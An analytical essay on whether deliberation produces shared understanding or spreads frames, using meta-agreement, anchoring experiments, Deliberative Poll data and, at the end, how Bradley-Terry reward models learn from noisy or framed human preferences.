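Ben, who worries about bills, ranks the options coal, gas, wind, solar. Ruth, who would pay a fair amount for cleaner air, ranks them wind, gas, solar, coal. They disagree about what to build, but both rankings fit a line that runs from coal through gas and wind to solar. Discussion might encourage rankings that fit such a line because people who defend a choice in public need reasons that others can accept. Someone who just likes wind farms will probably talk about emissions or cost.

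William Riker accepted that a shared view of the dimension would prevent cycles, but expected people to reach one only on "issues of minor importance". The Deliberative Polls fit that prediction, since gains were larger on low-salience issues. List adds that gains were also larger on issues that suit a single dimension, as expected if deliberation produces meta-agreement.

### When agreeing on the dimension is not enough

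In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), Jonathan Aldred criticised parts of Dryzek and List's argument. Ottonelli and Porello illustrate two of his objections with preferences about hair in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012). People might agree that colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order from left to right. Even if they agree that length matters, someone could like very short and very long hair but dislike everything in between.

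The theory becomes hard to test if a defender can explain any ranking that does not fit by a hidden dimension, such as this person's wish to look young. Ottonelli and Porello add that nobody can be sure people meant the same thing by a dimension until they rank the options. A ranking that does not fit may reveal an unnoticed disagreement, so it is a poor reason to call someone irrational.

They mainly argue that meta-agreement requires much more agreement than it seems to. If everyone cares only about cleanliness and agrees on the facts, everyone will have the same ranking. For people to disagree along one line, they need two values that put the options in exactly opposite orders. If wind power became cheaper than gas as well as cleaner, the orders would no longer be opposite. Someone who cared only about bills and someone who cared only about emissions would then have rankings that fit no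 shared line.

Even with exactly opposed values, people can have good reasons for rankings that do not line up. Suppose Ruth, Ben and Carla agree on these scores out of 10, but give cleanliness 80, 20 and 45 per cent of the weight respectively.

| | Cheapness | Cleanliness | Ruth's total | Ben's total | Carla's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Gas | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
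| Wind | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 |

Ruth ranks coal last, Ben ranks wind last and Carla ranks gas last, so no line fits all three rankings. Carla agrees that gas lies between the other two, but thinks it is a poor compromise. The majority preferences still don't form a cycle, because when people weigh two agreed scores, each pair of options changes order at most once as the weight on cleanliness rises. The majority therefore follows the person with the middle weight, who is Carla in this case.

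That protection disappears when there are three values. Suppose the neighbours agree on how gas, nuclear and wind power compare, but each judges them by a different standard.

| | What matters most | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Supplying power on demand | gas | nuclear | wind |
| Ben | Low emissions | nuclear | wind | gas |
| Carla | Quick construction | wind | gas | nuclear |

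Gas beats nuclear, nuclear beats wind and wind beats gas, each by two votes to one. A good discussion could even create this cycle by correcting mistaken beliefs about the options that had happened to give the neighbours similar rankings.

In practice, people also disagree about facts and the meanings of words. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political debates are about how to reach a shared goal. People who all say they want gender equality may disagree about whether different retirement ages for men and women promote or undermine it. They would use the same word for the dimension but order the policies differently along it.

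People can also reach the same ranking without meta-agreement. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of gender quotas, which various kinds of feminists and liberals have supported based on different ideas of equality.

List responds to the complaint that single-peakedness demands too much by arguing that weaker conditions also prevent cycles. One requires that, among any three options, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last. Consistent group decisions are therefore easier to achieve, but they give little evidence of whether people understand the issue in the same way.

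People may come to agree more on reasons without agreeing more on what to choose. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave AI language models contrasting personas and had them discuss policy. The models came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, and the Deliberative Reason Index did not improve.

Researchers could study meta-agreement more directly by asking participants to rank the options and, separately, to place them on a line from cheap to clean. If deliberation works as List describes, participants' placements should become more alike, and each person's ranking should fit their own placements better.

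### Copying someone else's ranking

List also mentions a "shallower mechanism", in which participants might copy opinion leaders whose rankings are already single-peaked. An expert who has spent years comparing power stations probably has a well-ordered view of them. Participants could adopt that expert's ranking without understanding the order behind it, much as voters can adopt a party's package of positions.

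Copying need not produce a consensus. If half of a group copies a leader who ranks the options coal, gas, wind, solar, and the other half copies one who ranks them in reverse, the group is completely polarised but *S* is 1. With three options, *S* would be 1 whichever two leaders people copied, because any two rankings fit some line. List and colleagues found that agreement on first choices did not generally rise in the Deliberative Polls. This is evidence against everyone copying the same leader, but people may still have copied different leaders.

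Their results on knowledge are better evidence. If copying mainly helps people who understand little, *S* should have risen most among the less informed, but it rose more among the better informed.

But factual knowledge is an imperfect test of whether people worked out their own rankings. A participant who listens closely to an expert will remember more facts and also be better able to copy the expert's ranking. Someone can know how much a wind farm costs without being able to explain why it belongs between gas and solar.

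A better test would be to ask participants to rank a new option. After the discussion, organisers could describe the cost and emissions of geothermal power, which no speaker had mentioned, and ask participants to add it to their rankings. Those who understood the trade-off between cost and emissions should be able to place it consistently with the rest of their ranking, while those who had memorised an expert's ranking would have no position to copy.

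### Fewer random answers

*S* can also rise when nobody's considered view has changed. With four options, a third of random rankings will fit any given line by chance. If a share *q* of participants answer at random, and a share *f* of the others have rankings that fit the line, then in a large group:

*S* = (1 − *q*) × *f* + *q*/3

In a hypothetical group, 80 per cent of considered rankings fit, as do a third of random ones. If 40 per cent of people answer at random before the event and 10 per cent do so afterwards, *S* rises from 0.61 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4/3) to 0.75 (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1/3). This rise of 0.14 is as large as the average rise on low-salience issues in the Deliberative Polls, even though the group has gained no shared understanding.

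Surveying people twice before the event and twice after it would test this explanation. The table compares two hypothetical groups, both with an *S* that rises from 0.61 to 0.75. It assumes that people who answer at random on one occasion are no more or less likely than others to do so on the other.

| | Random answers | Considered rankings that fit | *S* | People who give the same ranking twice |
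|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, if noise is the problem | 40% | 80% | 0.61 | 39% |
| Before, if people lack a shared dimension | 10% | 64% | 0.61 | 82% |
| After, in both cases | 10% | 80% | 0.75 | 82% |

The share of people who repeat their ranking would more than double if deliberation only reduced noise, but would stay the same if it only created a shared dimension.

Real mistakes are probably less drastic than a random ranking. If a person who makes a mistake swaps two neighbouring options in their considered ranking, and the considered rankings that do not fit are evenly spread, reducing mistakes from 40 to 10 per cent would raise *S* only from 0.71 to 0.78. People often confuse the two options they like best, and swapping those never stops a single-peaked ranking from fitting.

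Less noise could explain much of the pattern in the Deliberative Polls. People who have already thought about a salient issue have less noise to remove, and those who learn most during the event may also settle their rankings most firmly. Less noise could also explain the larger gains on issues with a natural dimension, because removing random answers raises *S* more when the considered rankings line up well. For example, cutting noise from 40 to 10 per cent raises *S* by 0.14 if *f* is 80 per cent but by only 0.05 if *f* is 50 per cent. The New Haven experiment shows that discussing revenue sharing raised *S*, but not whether the discussion gave people a shared dimension, a ranking to copy or a reason to answer more carefully.

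Less noise is probably not the whole explanation, however. Random answers favour neither option in a pair, so removing them should strengthen an existing majority rather than reverse it. But the winning option changed on eight of the thirteen issues. Many people must also have changed their considered rankings, unless the original majorities were small enough for chance to reverse.

### What simulated voters can show

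Simulations can show whether a process is capable of raising *S*, though not whether it happens in real groups. In Rad and Roy's model, from *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, a voter who hears someone else's ranking chooses a new one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*b* × *d*(own, new)² + (1 − *b*) × *d*(heard, new)²

Here *b* is the voter's bias towards their own view, from 0 to 1, and *d* is the distance between two rankings. One of the model's three measures of distance in effect counts how many swaps of neighbouring options turn one ranking into the other. Suppose Ruth's ranking of uses for the empty plot is library, playground, car park, and she hears that Carla's is car park, library, playground. These rankings are two swaps apart. If Ruth keeps her ranking, the quantity is 4(1 − *b*). If she moves halfway, to library, car park, playground,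 it is 1. She therefore moves halfway if *b* is between 0.25 and 0.75, and adopts Carla's ranking if *b* is below 0.25.

The table shows what the rule implies for voters with stronger biases when there are three options and no ties.

| Bias (*b*) | Hears a ranking one swap away | Two swaps away | Three swaps away (the exact reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | stays | moves one swap | moves one swap |
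| 0.75 to 0.83 | stays | stays | moves one swap |
| Above 0.83 | stays | stays | stays |

When the bias is between 0.5 and 0.75, voters keep moving until no two rankings in the group are more than one swap apart. *S* is then 1 and a cycle is impossible, but only because the voters nearly agree.

When the bias is between 0.75 and 0.83, voters respond only to the exact reverse of their own ranking, so they stop changing their rankings once no two voters hold exactly opposite ones. This can leave a group with the three rankings of the empty plot that Ruth, Ben and Carla started with, which form a cycle even though none is the reverse of another.

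Sahrani replicated the model with 51 voters who started with random rankings of three candidates, running it 100 times at each level of bias. Cycles disappeared when the bias was below about 0.73. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, some groups that had started without a cycle developed one when distance was measured in swaps, but not under the other two measures of distance.

Rad and Roy also allowed ties in the rankings. When voters had a strong bias towards their own views, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences. Neither this result nor the rise in single-plateaued rankings depended on whether the voters reached meta-agreement.

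The cycles in the version without ties arise because strongly biased voters listen only to their exact opposites, which is an odd assumption. Other models assume the reverse. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), voters interact only with people whose rankings are close to their own, and List describes a model by Perote-Peña and Piggins in which people can be persuaded only by those with similar views. Listening to similar people seems more realistic, so the simulated cycles are weak evidence that stubborn people create cycles in real discussions.

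Sahrani also proved that voters can manipulate this kind of deliberation. Suppose everyone else ranks the playground first, the library second and the car park third, with a bias of 0.6. If Ruth honestly announces library, playground, car park, the others keep their ranking, because hers is only one swap away. If she exaggerates with library, car park, playground, the others move halfway towards that ranking, which brings them to her real one. Sahrani notes that in a real discussion, people may be less convincing when they defend a view they do not hold.

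Ruth's trick works because a lie about the playground and the car park changes how others compare the playground with the library. A theorem that List describes shows how hard it is to prevent this. Suppose there are more than two options, and a deliberative process always produces proper rankings, changes nothing when the group is unanimous and lets everyone's starting view matter at least sometimes. If each person's new view of two options also depends only on how the group first ranked those two, the process cannot change anyone's ranking. To change minds, deliberation has to break one of these conditions. The most plausible way is to let people learn about one pair of options from views about other pairs, as they would if they used a shared dimension.

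Positions could also come together without shared understanding through anchoring, in which people's views drift towards a figure or proposal they have just seen. In *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026), people bargain in pairs, and if a pair fails to agree, the previous pair's outcome stands. That outcome also shifts the positions they express towards it before bargaining starts.

Sahrani's own model, in which voters average their beliefs about the candidates as well as their opinions, comes closer to meta-agreement. Sahrani tested the part about opinions on data from America in One Room, an event at which a representative sample of American voters discussed policy before the 2020 election. The data were complete for 247 of the 523 participants.

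In the first few rounds, the model predicted the average opinions of groups of similar participants fairly well, but it predicted individuals badly. A participant's score before the event predicted their final score better than the model did after any round. Conservative participants changed most, whereas the model predicted that liberals would. Repeated averaging also removed extreme opinions that real participants kept. Sahrani concluded that the model is a bad approximation of human deliberation.

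Predictions were better when they were based on the assumption that voters trust their own opinions more if others trust them than on the assumption that voters trust people with high knowledge scores. This might suggest that participants do not simply follow the best informed. But the knowledge test had only seven questions, about government institutions, and Sahrani did not put the different kinds of trust on the same scale.

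Participants had not ranked any candidates, so Sahrani had to invent some to simulate rankings. Each voter's beliefs about the candidates included a random error with a standard deviation of 1.37 points, on a scale from 0 to 10. If seven people average their beliefs equally, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1.37/√7, or 0.52. Some of the rise in *S* in this model may therefore come from averaging out noise that Sahrani added.

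The seven would then agree exactly on where the candidates stand, but they would also share any remaining error. Shared error can make a group less accurate even as its members learn. Cozic and Roy (2024), in *Introduction*, describe simulations by Hendrik Siebe in which deliberation could make individuals' judgments more accurate but the group's judgment less accurate.

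## Whether deliberation removes framing effects or spreads a new frame

People's answers can be consistent with one another even when the first was close to arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) demonstrated this with prices in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showing 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

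Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered between two and three and a half times as much as those in the lowest fifth. But the two groups largely agreed on how the products compared.

| | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Rare wine divided by average wine | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
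| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Keyboard divided by trackball | 1.86 | 2.13 |

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of an exact one. Suppose Ruth would pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If seeing an arbitrary number prompts her to consider paying $25 for the average wine and she agrees, she will price the rare wine above $25. Her answers will be transitive, and if she remembers them she can repeat them next month. But she could have given different, equally orderly prices if she had seen a different number.

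An arbitrary number can also raise constraint. Students' numbers correlated at 0.42 with their prices for the trackball and 0.52 with their prices for the keyboard. This alone would have given the two sets of prices a correlation of about 0.21 (0.415 × 0.516). A frame could have the same effect if it influenced some people more than others, but if it moved everyone's opinions by the same amount, it would change only the averages.

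### Practice, checking and company

In another of the experiments, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise and named the payment they would need to hear it again. The researchers had first asked some of them about a payment of 10 cents and others about 50 cents. The first group wanted 40 cents on average, and the second wanted 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds. After each answer, a computer asked whether the person would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and pointed out any contradiction so that they could reconsider. These checks made each price consistent with the person's other answers in that round but did not remove the influence of the starting number.

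Hearing other numbers later only partly removed the effect of the first. Ariely and colleagues asked 44 people about payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, for three different noises. After the first question, the two groups' prices differed by 39 cents. After the third, when everyone had considered the same three payments, they still differed by 18 cents. If arguments work the same way, the side that speaks first at a deliberative event has an advantage. Organisers could check for this by randomising the order of speakers.

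The researchers also ran auctions in groups of six to eight, writing everyone's bids on a board. Everyone in a group had started with the same payment, either 10 cents or $1. Bids moved closer together within seven of the eight groups, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not converge. For the longest noise, the 10-cent groups asked for an average of 67 cents and the $1 groups asked for $2.11. Bidders saw each other's numbers but exchanged no reasons, so a discussion might have done more to close this gap. Still, someone who watched only one group might have thought its members were agreeing because they were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

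In a version with 90 students and longer noises, students with high social security numbers wanted an average of $5.76 to listen to the noise, while those with low numbers wanted $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their numbers made no significant difference. They seem to have had a fairly settled sense of how unpleasant the noise was but no settled price for it. People may therefore be easier to influence when a survey asks for an amount, such as how much to spend on a library, than when it asks them to rank options.

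### How well the pricing result has held up

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found that anchoring had very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods and no effect on the prices they put on lotteries. Another team failed to replicate the experiment with noises, but Data Colada, a blog about research methods, pointed out that participants in the replication had also responded less to how long the noise lasted. Relative to the effect of duration, the starting number mattered about as much as in the original experiment.

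Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results differed. In their first study, 116 students priced six products, and those with the highest numbers offered 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those with the lowest. It made no significant difference how the researchers recruited people, where the numbers came from or whether they presented the task as a class exercise. In another study, asking people to recall what they had paid for similar products did not weaken the effect. Across five studies, the average correlation between people's numbers and the prices they offered was 0.27.

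*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) found almost the same average across 53 studies. The correlation was 0.21 for random numbers and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the product, such as a price someone else had supposedly paid. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger review of 2,601 results on many kinds of judgment, reports a large effect overall but a smaller one or none for random numbers.

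A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in prices, so a random number usually has a weak influence. The relevant numbers account for about 17 per cent. Figures in a briefing, such as the estimated cost of a library, are also relevant and will probably influence people more than a social security number would. But people may be right to use these figures, which makes it harder to tell whether the briefing has informed or steered them.

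### Whether conversation cancels a frame

The same difficulty applies to frames, because they draw attention to considerations that people may care about. In 2003, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation weakens their effect. Participants read an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests, and some of them then discussed the issue. The choice of article affected the opinions of people who did not discuss the issue and of those who talked only with others who had read the same article. The effect disappeared in groups that combined readers of both articles.

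Druckman reported similar results in 2004 for questions that describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. Talking with people who had read the other description weakened or removed the framing effect, while talking with people who had read the same description reduced it less. These experiments support talking with people who have seen an issue presented differently more than they support talking in general.

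However, a frame can stop making a difference without people returning to the view they would have held without it. Suppose average support for the reform is 5 out of 10 among people who read nothing, 6 among those who read about special interests and 3 among those who read about free speech. The table shows three possible results of discussion in mixed groups.

| What happens in the discussion | Special-interest readers | Free-speech readers | Gap |
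|---|---|---|---|
| People give both frames equal weight | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| The special-interest frame wins | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| People return to their earlier view | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The framing effect disappears in all three cases, even though one frame has taken over in the second. Researchers could identify the second case by including a comparison group that neither read an article nor discussed the issue, although those people would already have frames from the news and friends. None of these results would reveal a consideration that both articles left out, such as the cost of enforcing the rules.

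People may also be able to resist frames without attending a deliberative event. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in a handbook on deliberative democracy, uses psychological research on elaboration (thinking carefully about a message) to argue that people can get much of the benefit of deliberation in other ways. Blumenau's experiment did not test whether listing reasons protects people from a frame.

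### How an event can supply a frame

Participants in a Deliberative Poll bring different views, which should help them challenge a frame. But they all read the same briefing, like Druckman and Nelson's groups of people who had read the same article. Even for a balanced briefing, someone has to choose which two sides to present. If the briefing on Ruth's empty plot gives equal space to children's play and parking, readers may never consider selling the land to pay for a clinic.

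The list of options can have the same effect, since participants can only rank what is on it. Experts may disagree about the answer but share an assumption about what matters, such as keeping costs down. A moderator who asks the group to look for common ground may make private interests seem less legitimate. The final questionnaire can also remind people which reasons the organisers consider relevant.

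Critics on the left and right have accused organisers of exploiting this influence. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, quote the American judge Richard Posner, who suspected "a power grab by the articulate class". They also quote the economist Dean Baker, who dismissed a set of forums on the American budget as a "propaganda exercise" after criticising the discussion materials and noting that one funder was a prominent conservative.

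Mauro Barisione argued in 2012 that framing is a serious challenge for deliberative democracy because forums are themselves framed settings. In 2014, Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren accepted that frames can distort deliberation but argued that a well-designed forum can make them explicit so that participants can examine them.

Participants can do this most easily when someone in the room sees the issue differently. It is harder to notice an assumption that the briefing, the experts and all the participants share. Even knowing where an influence came from may not be enough to remove it. The business students had written down their social security numbers, and few could have had a good reason to think the digits had anything to do with the wine. Yoon and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which only 34 and 15 per cent of participants considered such numbers informative.

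Practice in deliberation might make people better at reframing an issue. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, describe a way to test this by comparing groups of students who have had more and less exposure to deliberative practice.

### Whether Deliberative Polls push people in one direction

If organisers had a consistent agenda, or if deliberation itself favoured certain values, opinions should move in the same direction at many events. Gastil and colleagues looked for this pattern in 65 survey statements from Deliberative Polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed five kinds of values. The researchers then tested whether support rose more for statements that expressed a particular value.

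The correlation with change was 0.02 for liberalism, so the Polls did not generally move people to the left or the right. It was 0.21 for cosmopolitanism (here meaning looking at issues across national borders), 0.17 for egalitarianism, 0.11 for collectivism, and −0.13 for sustainability.

This is weak evidence of a bias towards cosmopolitan values. Gastil and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the expected direction. With two-tailed tests, none of the five correlations would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The reported *p*-value for collectivism is 0.09, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements should give about 0.19, so either the *p*-value or the correlation is probably wrong. Statements from the same Poll shared a briefing and participants, which makes the results even less certain. The sample also included only statements on which opinion had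 changed significantly, because the organisers had not published the others.

The pattern was stronger for 25 statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs, with correlations of 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. The researchers separated out these statements only after seeing their first results, so the finding needs confirming with new data. Even if it holds, participants may have absorbed the experts' outlook or learned facts that happened to support cosmopolitan and collectivist conclusions.

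Gastil and colleagues suggest that the format of deliberation could favour some values. A process that treats participants equally and asks them to seek the common good may bring egalitarian and collectivist considerations to mind, even if the briefing is fair.

Framing could still have influenced individual events even if the test found no overall bias. If a briefing pushed people to the left on energy and another pushed them to the right on crime, the two effects would cancel out. The test can detect an influence that is the same across events, but most worries about briefings and lists of options concern influences that differ between events.

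### Whether people change places or move together

Average changes in opinion also don't show how individuals moved. If average support for a policy rises by a point, everyone's support may have risen by a point, or some former opponents may have become its strongest supporters while others hardly changed. Goyal and colleagues use the term "opinion mixing" for changes in how people rank from least to most supportive. They suggest that mixing is more consistent with people reconsidering their views, and that conformity or entrenchment may be the cause when the ranking stays the same.

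They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If everyone's answer rises by two points, or moves halfway towards the average, the order of respondents stays the same and τ is 1. If the second answers are unrelated to the first, τ is about 0. The share of pairs whose order reversed is (1 − τ)/2, after a small adjustment to break ties between people who gave the same answer. The table gives results for the median question in the two online polls run with Meta.

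| Poll | Group | People | τ | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | Deliberated | 6,342 | 0.248 | 37.6% |
| Metaverse, 2022 | Control | 6,101 | 0.296 | 35.2% |
| Generative AI, 2023 | Deliberated | 1,529 | 0.327 | 33.7% |
| Generative AI, 2023 | Control | 1,094 | 0.385 | 30.8% |

Deliberation increased mixing on nearly every question, but only by two or three percentage points, and most of the reordering also occurred in the control groups.

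Noise accounts for much of the reordering in the control group, and more noise after the event could explain the greater reordering among participants. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the 2022 values of τ correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.45 in the control group and 0.38 among participants. If nobody's underlying opinion changed and answers normally have a reliability of 0.45, a drop to 0.32 in the reliability of the participants' second survey would produce their result. So would a greater real change of opinion among participants, with no change in reliability. Two surveys are not enough to tell which explanation is right, even with a control group.

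Goyal and colleagues also found that participants with extreme opinions moved towards the middle slightly more than similar people in the control group. This adds little, because it nearly follows from the lower correlation between the two surveys. When the spread of opinions stays the same, their measure of this movement equals √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is that correlation. The fall in *r* would therefore raise this measure by about 0.03 in 2022 and 0.04 in 2023. The actual differences were 0.02 and 0.05.

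Even real mixing doesn't rule out conformity, because participants talk in separate small groups. Suppose two groups discuss a proposal that people rate from 0 to 10. In one group, a persuasive supporter raises everyone's rating by three points, and in the other, a persuasive opponent lowers everyone's by three.

| | Room | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 8 |
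| Carla | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Three of the six pairs change places, so τ is 0, the same as for random answers, even though everyone followed their own room. Researchers could check for this by calculating τ separately within each room, where it stays at 1 in this example. Conversely, people can keep their order after reflecting carefully, for instance if they all learn that a policy costs half as much as they had thought and raise their support by the same amount.

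Changes in the spread of opinions are better evidence that participants did not all drift towards one position. In the 2022 poll, opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two in the control group. A single frame that pulled everyone towards the same answer would have reduced the spread. In 2023, however, the spread increased on only four of 44 questions among people who deliberated, compared with one in the control group.

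Goyal and colleagues found that the American college groups shifted further towards well-justified views. Reasons may have persuaded people, or a frame may have spread. The finding can't separate the two, because an AI model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", and a vivid anecdote is also a good way to spread a frame. New ideas had no detectable effect, which the researchers contrast with the effect of justification. But the estimate for new ideas is imprecise, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the difference between the two effects is not significant (*p* is about 0.1).

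### Observations that would separate the two readings

The most informative experiment would randomly assign each group one of two briefings. Both would be accurate and cover the same options, but one might present the empty plot as a question about children and the other as a question about the town's budget. If discussion helps people notice how their briefing framed the issue, the two sets of groups should differ after reading and agree more closely after talking. If discussion spreads the frame within each group, the gap should remain or grow.

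| What researchers observe | If people work out their own view | If people adopt the event's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinions under different briefings | They converge during discussion | They stay apart |
| How groups with different briefings order the options | Most settle on a similar order | The order depends on the briefing |
| Answers to reworded questions | Little change | Answers shift when the wording no longer matches the briefing |
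| The gap between briefings months later | It stays small | It persists, or shrinks as people forget |

Agreement between separate groups is weak evidence that deliberation removes framing effects if they all read the same briefing. In the noise auctions, groups that started from the same payment had similar prices because of it. If groups with different briefings all came to see energy policy as a trade-off between cost and emissions, it would be more plausible that participants had worked out that trade-off themselves. They might still have picked it up from the news beforehand, so researchers would also need to know how participants ranked the options before the event.

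A cheaper test is to reword the questions. After the event, researchers could ask half of the participants about "raising taxes" and the other half about "asking the highest earners to pay a little more", and do the same with a control group. If the wording changed participants' answers less than the control group's, that would suggest that participants' views depended less on the words. Researchers could also ask for different types of answer. Ruth, for example, could rank the library against other uses of public money and also say how much she would spend on it. Since the starting number in the noise experiment affected prices but not rankings, a view that appears in both kinds of answer is less likely to come from a figure in the briefing. But someone who has thoroughly absorbed a frame could still give consistent answers in both tests.

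Measuring opinions again after a delay helps because some framing effects are short-lived. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, they had faded about ten days later. If opinions that changed at a weekend event later return to where they started, recently heard considerations probably caused much of the change. If the new opinions last, the cause is less clear, because people may be remembering and repeating an answer that a frame first produced. Randomly assigning briefings would help here too, because a lasting gap between groups that read different briefings could not come from anything they had all learned.

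Such an experiment needs many participants, because people in the same group influence one another. Suppose 200 people meet in 20 groups of ten, half the groups receive each briefing, and group membership accounts for a tenth of the variation in opinions. The event then provides about as much information as 105 independent people. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.55 standard deviations, which is larger than many framing effects. With as many participants as the 2023 online poll, it would have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. Large online polls, which already assign people to rooms at random, could therefore run this test by giving some rooms a different briefing.

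## What deliberated preferences change for a system that learns from them

If a briefing steers the people at a deliberative event, it will also steer any AI system that learns from their answers. Such a system usually has a record of people's choices but not of their discussion. The more consistent those choices are, the further apart it scores the options, whether or not the choices rank them in the right order.

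### How a learner turns choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit model that researchers fit to choice experiments, but with a single score for each option. It multiplies the gap between two scores by the scale, which developers usually set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With only two options, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if people choose A 62 times out of 100, the gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.5.

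Because the model assumes that errors are independent and equally large for every pair, it can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, A should beat C 69 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a weaker condition shared by all models of this family, which is that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

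In practice, the size of the errors depends on which pair is being compared. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. This may be because people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, so unrelated variation affects their votes less. To test whether deliberation made choices less random, researchers should therefore use the same pairs before and after.

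Uneven errors can even make the wrong option rank first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is better than B and B is better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily. Suppose they make each comparison 100 times.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 88 to 12 |

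A beats both B and C. But when every pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their total wins, so B ranks first with 128 wins to A's 120. Deliberation could create this problem if a group spends its weekend on B and C, because its members may become much more consistent about that pair and stay just as erratic about the other two pairs.

### How often people reverse their judgments

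In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared the same AI responses twice and repeated 68 per cent of their choices. They repeated 74 per cent of the choices they had first described as strong preferences and 59 per cent of those they had described as slight. With only 75 comparisons, that difference could easily be chance, but the researchers kept only strong preferences when they built and tested their reward model. This should make the data cleaner, but it removes the close calls, where deliberation might help most.

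In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over several sessions within about two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from the person's own most common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. At those rates, two answers from the same person would disagree roughly 11 to 32 per cent of the time, so people were about as unstable on the hardest pairs as the ten people were on AI responses.

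People who took longer over the kidney choices made slightly less stable choices, even after adjusting for how hard they found each pair. Thinking longer may not have caused this, since people who are unsure tend to hesitate. Neither study tested whether deliberation would make people reverse fewer of their judgments.

### Cycles in individuals and in crowds

At a reversal rate of 32 per cent, noise alone would produce a cycle in about one in six sets of three comparisons, so researchers would need many repeated comparisons from each person to tell real cycles from noise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

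The evidence about AI outputs comes mainly from pooled votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three older chatbots in the Arena data whose majority results form a cycle, although one model still beats all the others. Xing found that 4.2 per cent of the variation in the odds between 32 models could not be reproduced by any set of scores, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise (*p* = 0.008). Cycles therefore seem to be real but small in these data.

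They can arise even when no individual voter has them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes this point with the same kind of majority cycle that Ruth, Ben and Carla produced.

The closest evidence on individuals comes from a study of public budgets, *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025). In it, 69 of 76 participants made transitive choices within every group of comparisons. But when the researchers transformed the options to different degrees, only 26 participants kept the same order throughout. Testing for transitivity within one set of questions would have missed most of this inconsistency.

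### Noise that averages out and a frame that does not

Suppose people would value A 0.5 more than B if they considered everything relevant. They all read a briefing that leaves out A's main advantage, which lowers A's value to them by 0.8. The table shows what a learner would conclude, with and without this omission, if deliberation doubled the scale from 1 to 2.

| | Choices that go to A | Gap the learner fits (A minus B) | Chance that B wins a majority of 101 choices |
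|---|---|---|---|
| No frame, scale 1 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| No frame, scale 2 | 73% | 1.0 | Under 0.1% |
| Frame, scale 1 | 43% | −0.3 | 93% |
| Frame, scale 2 | 35% | −0.6 | 99.9% |

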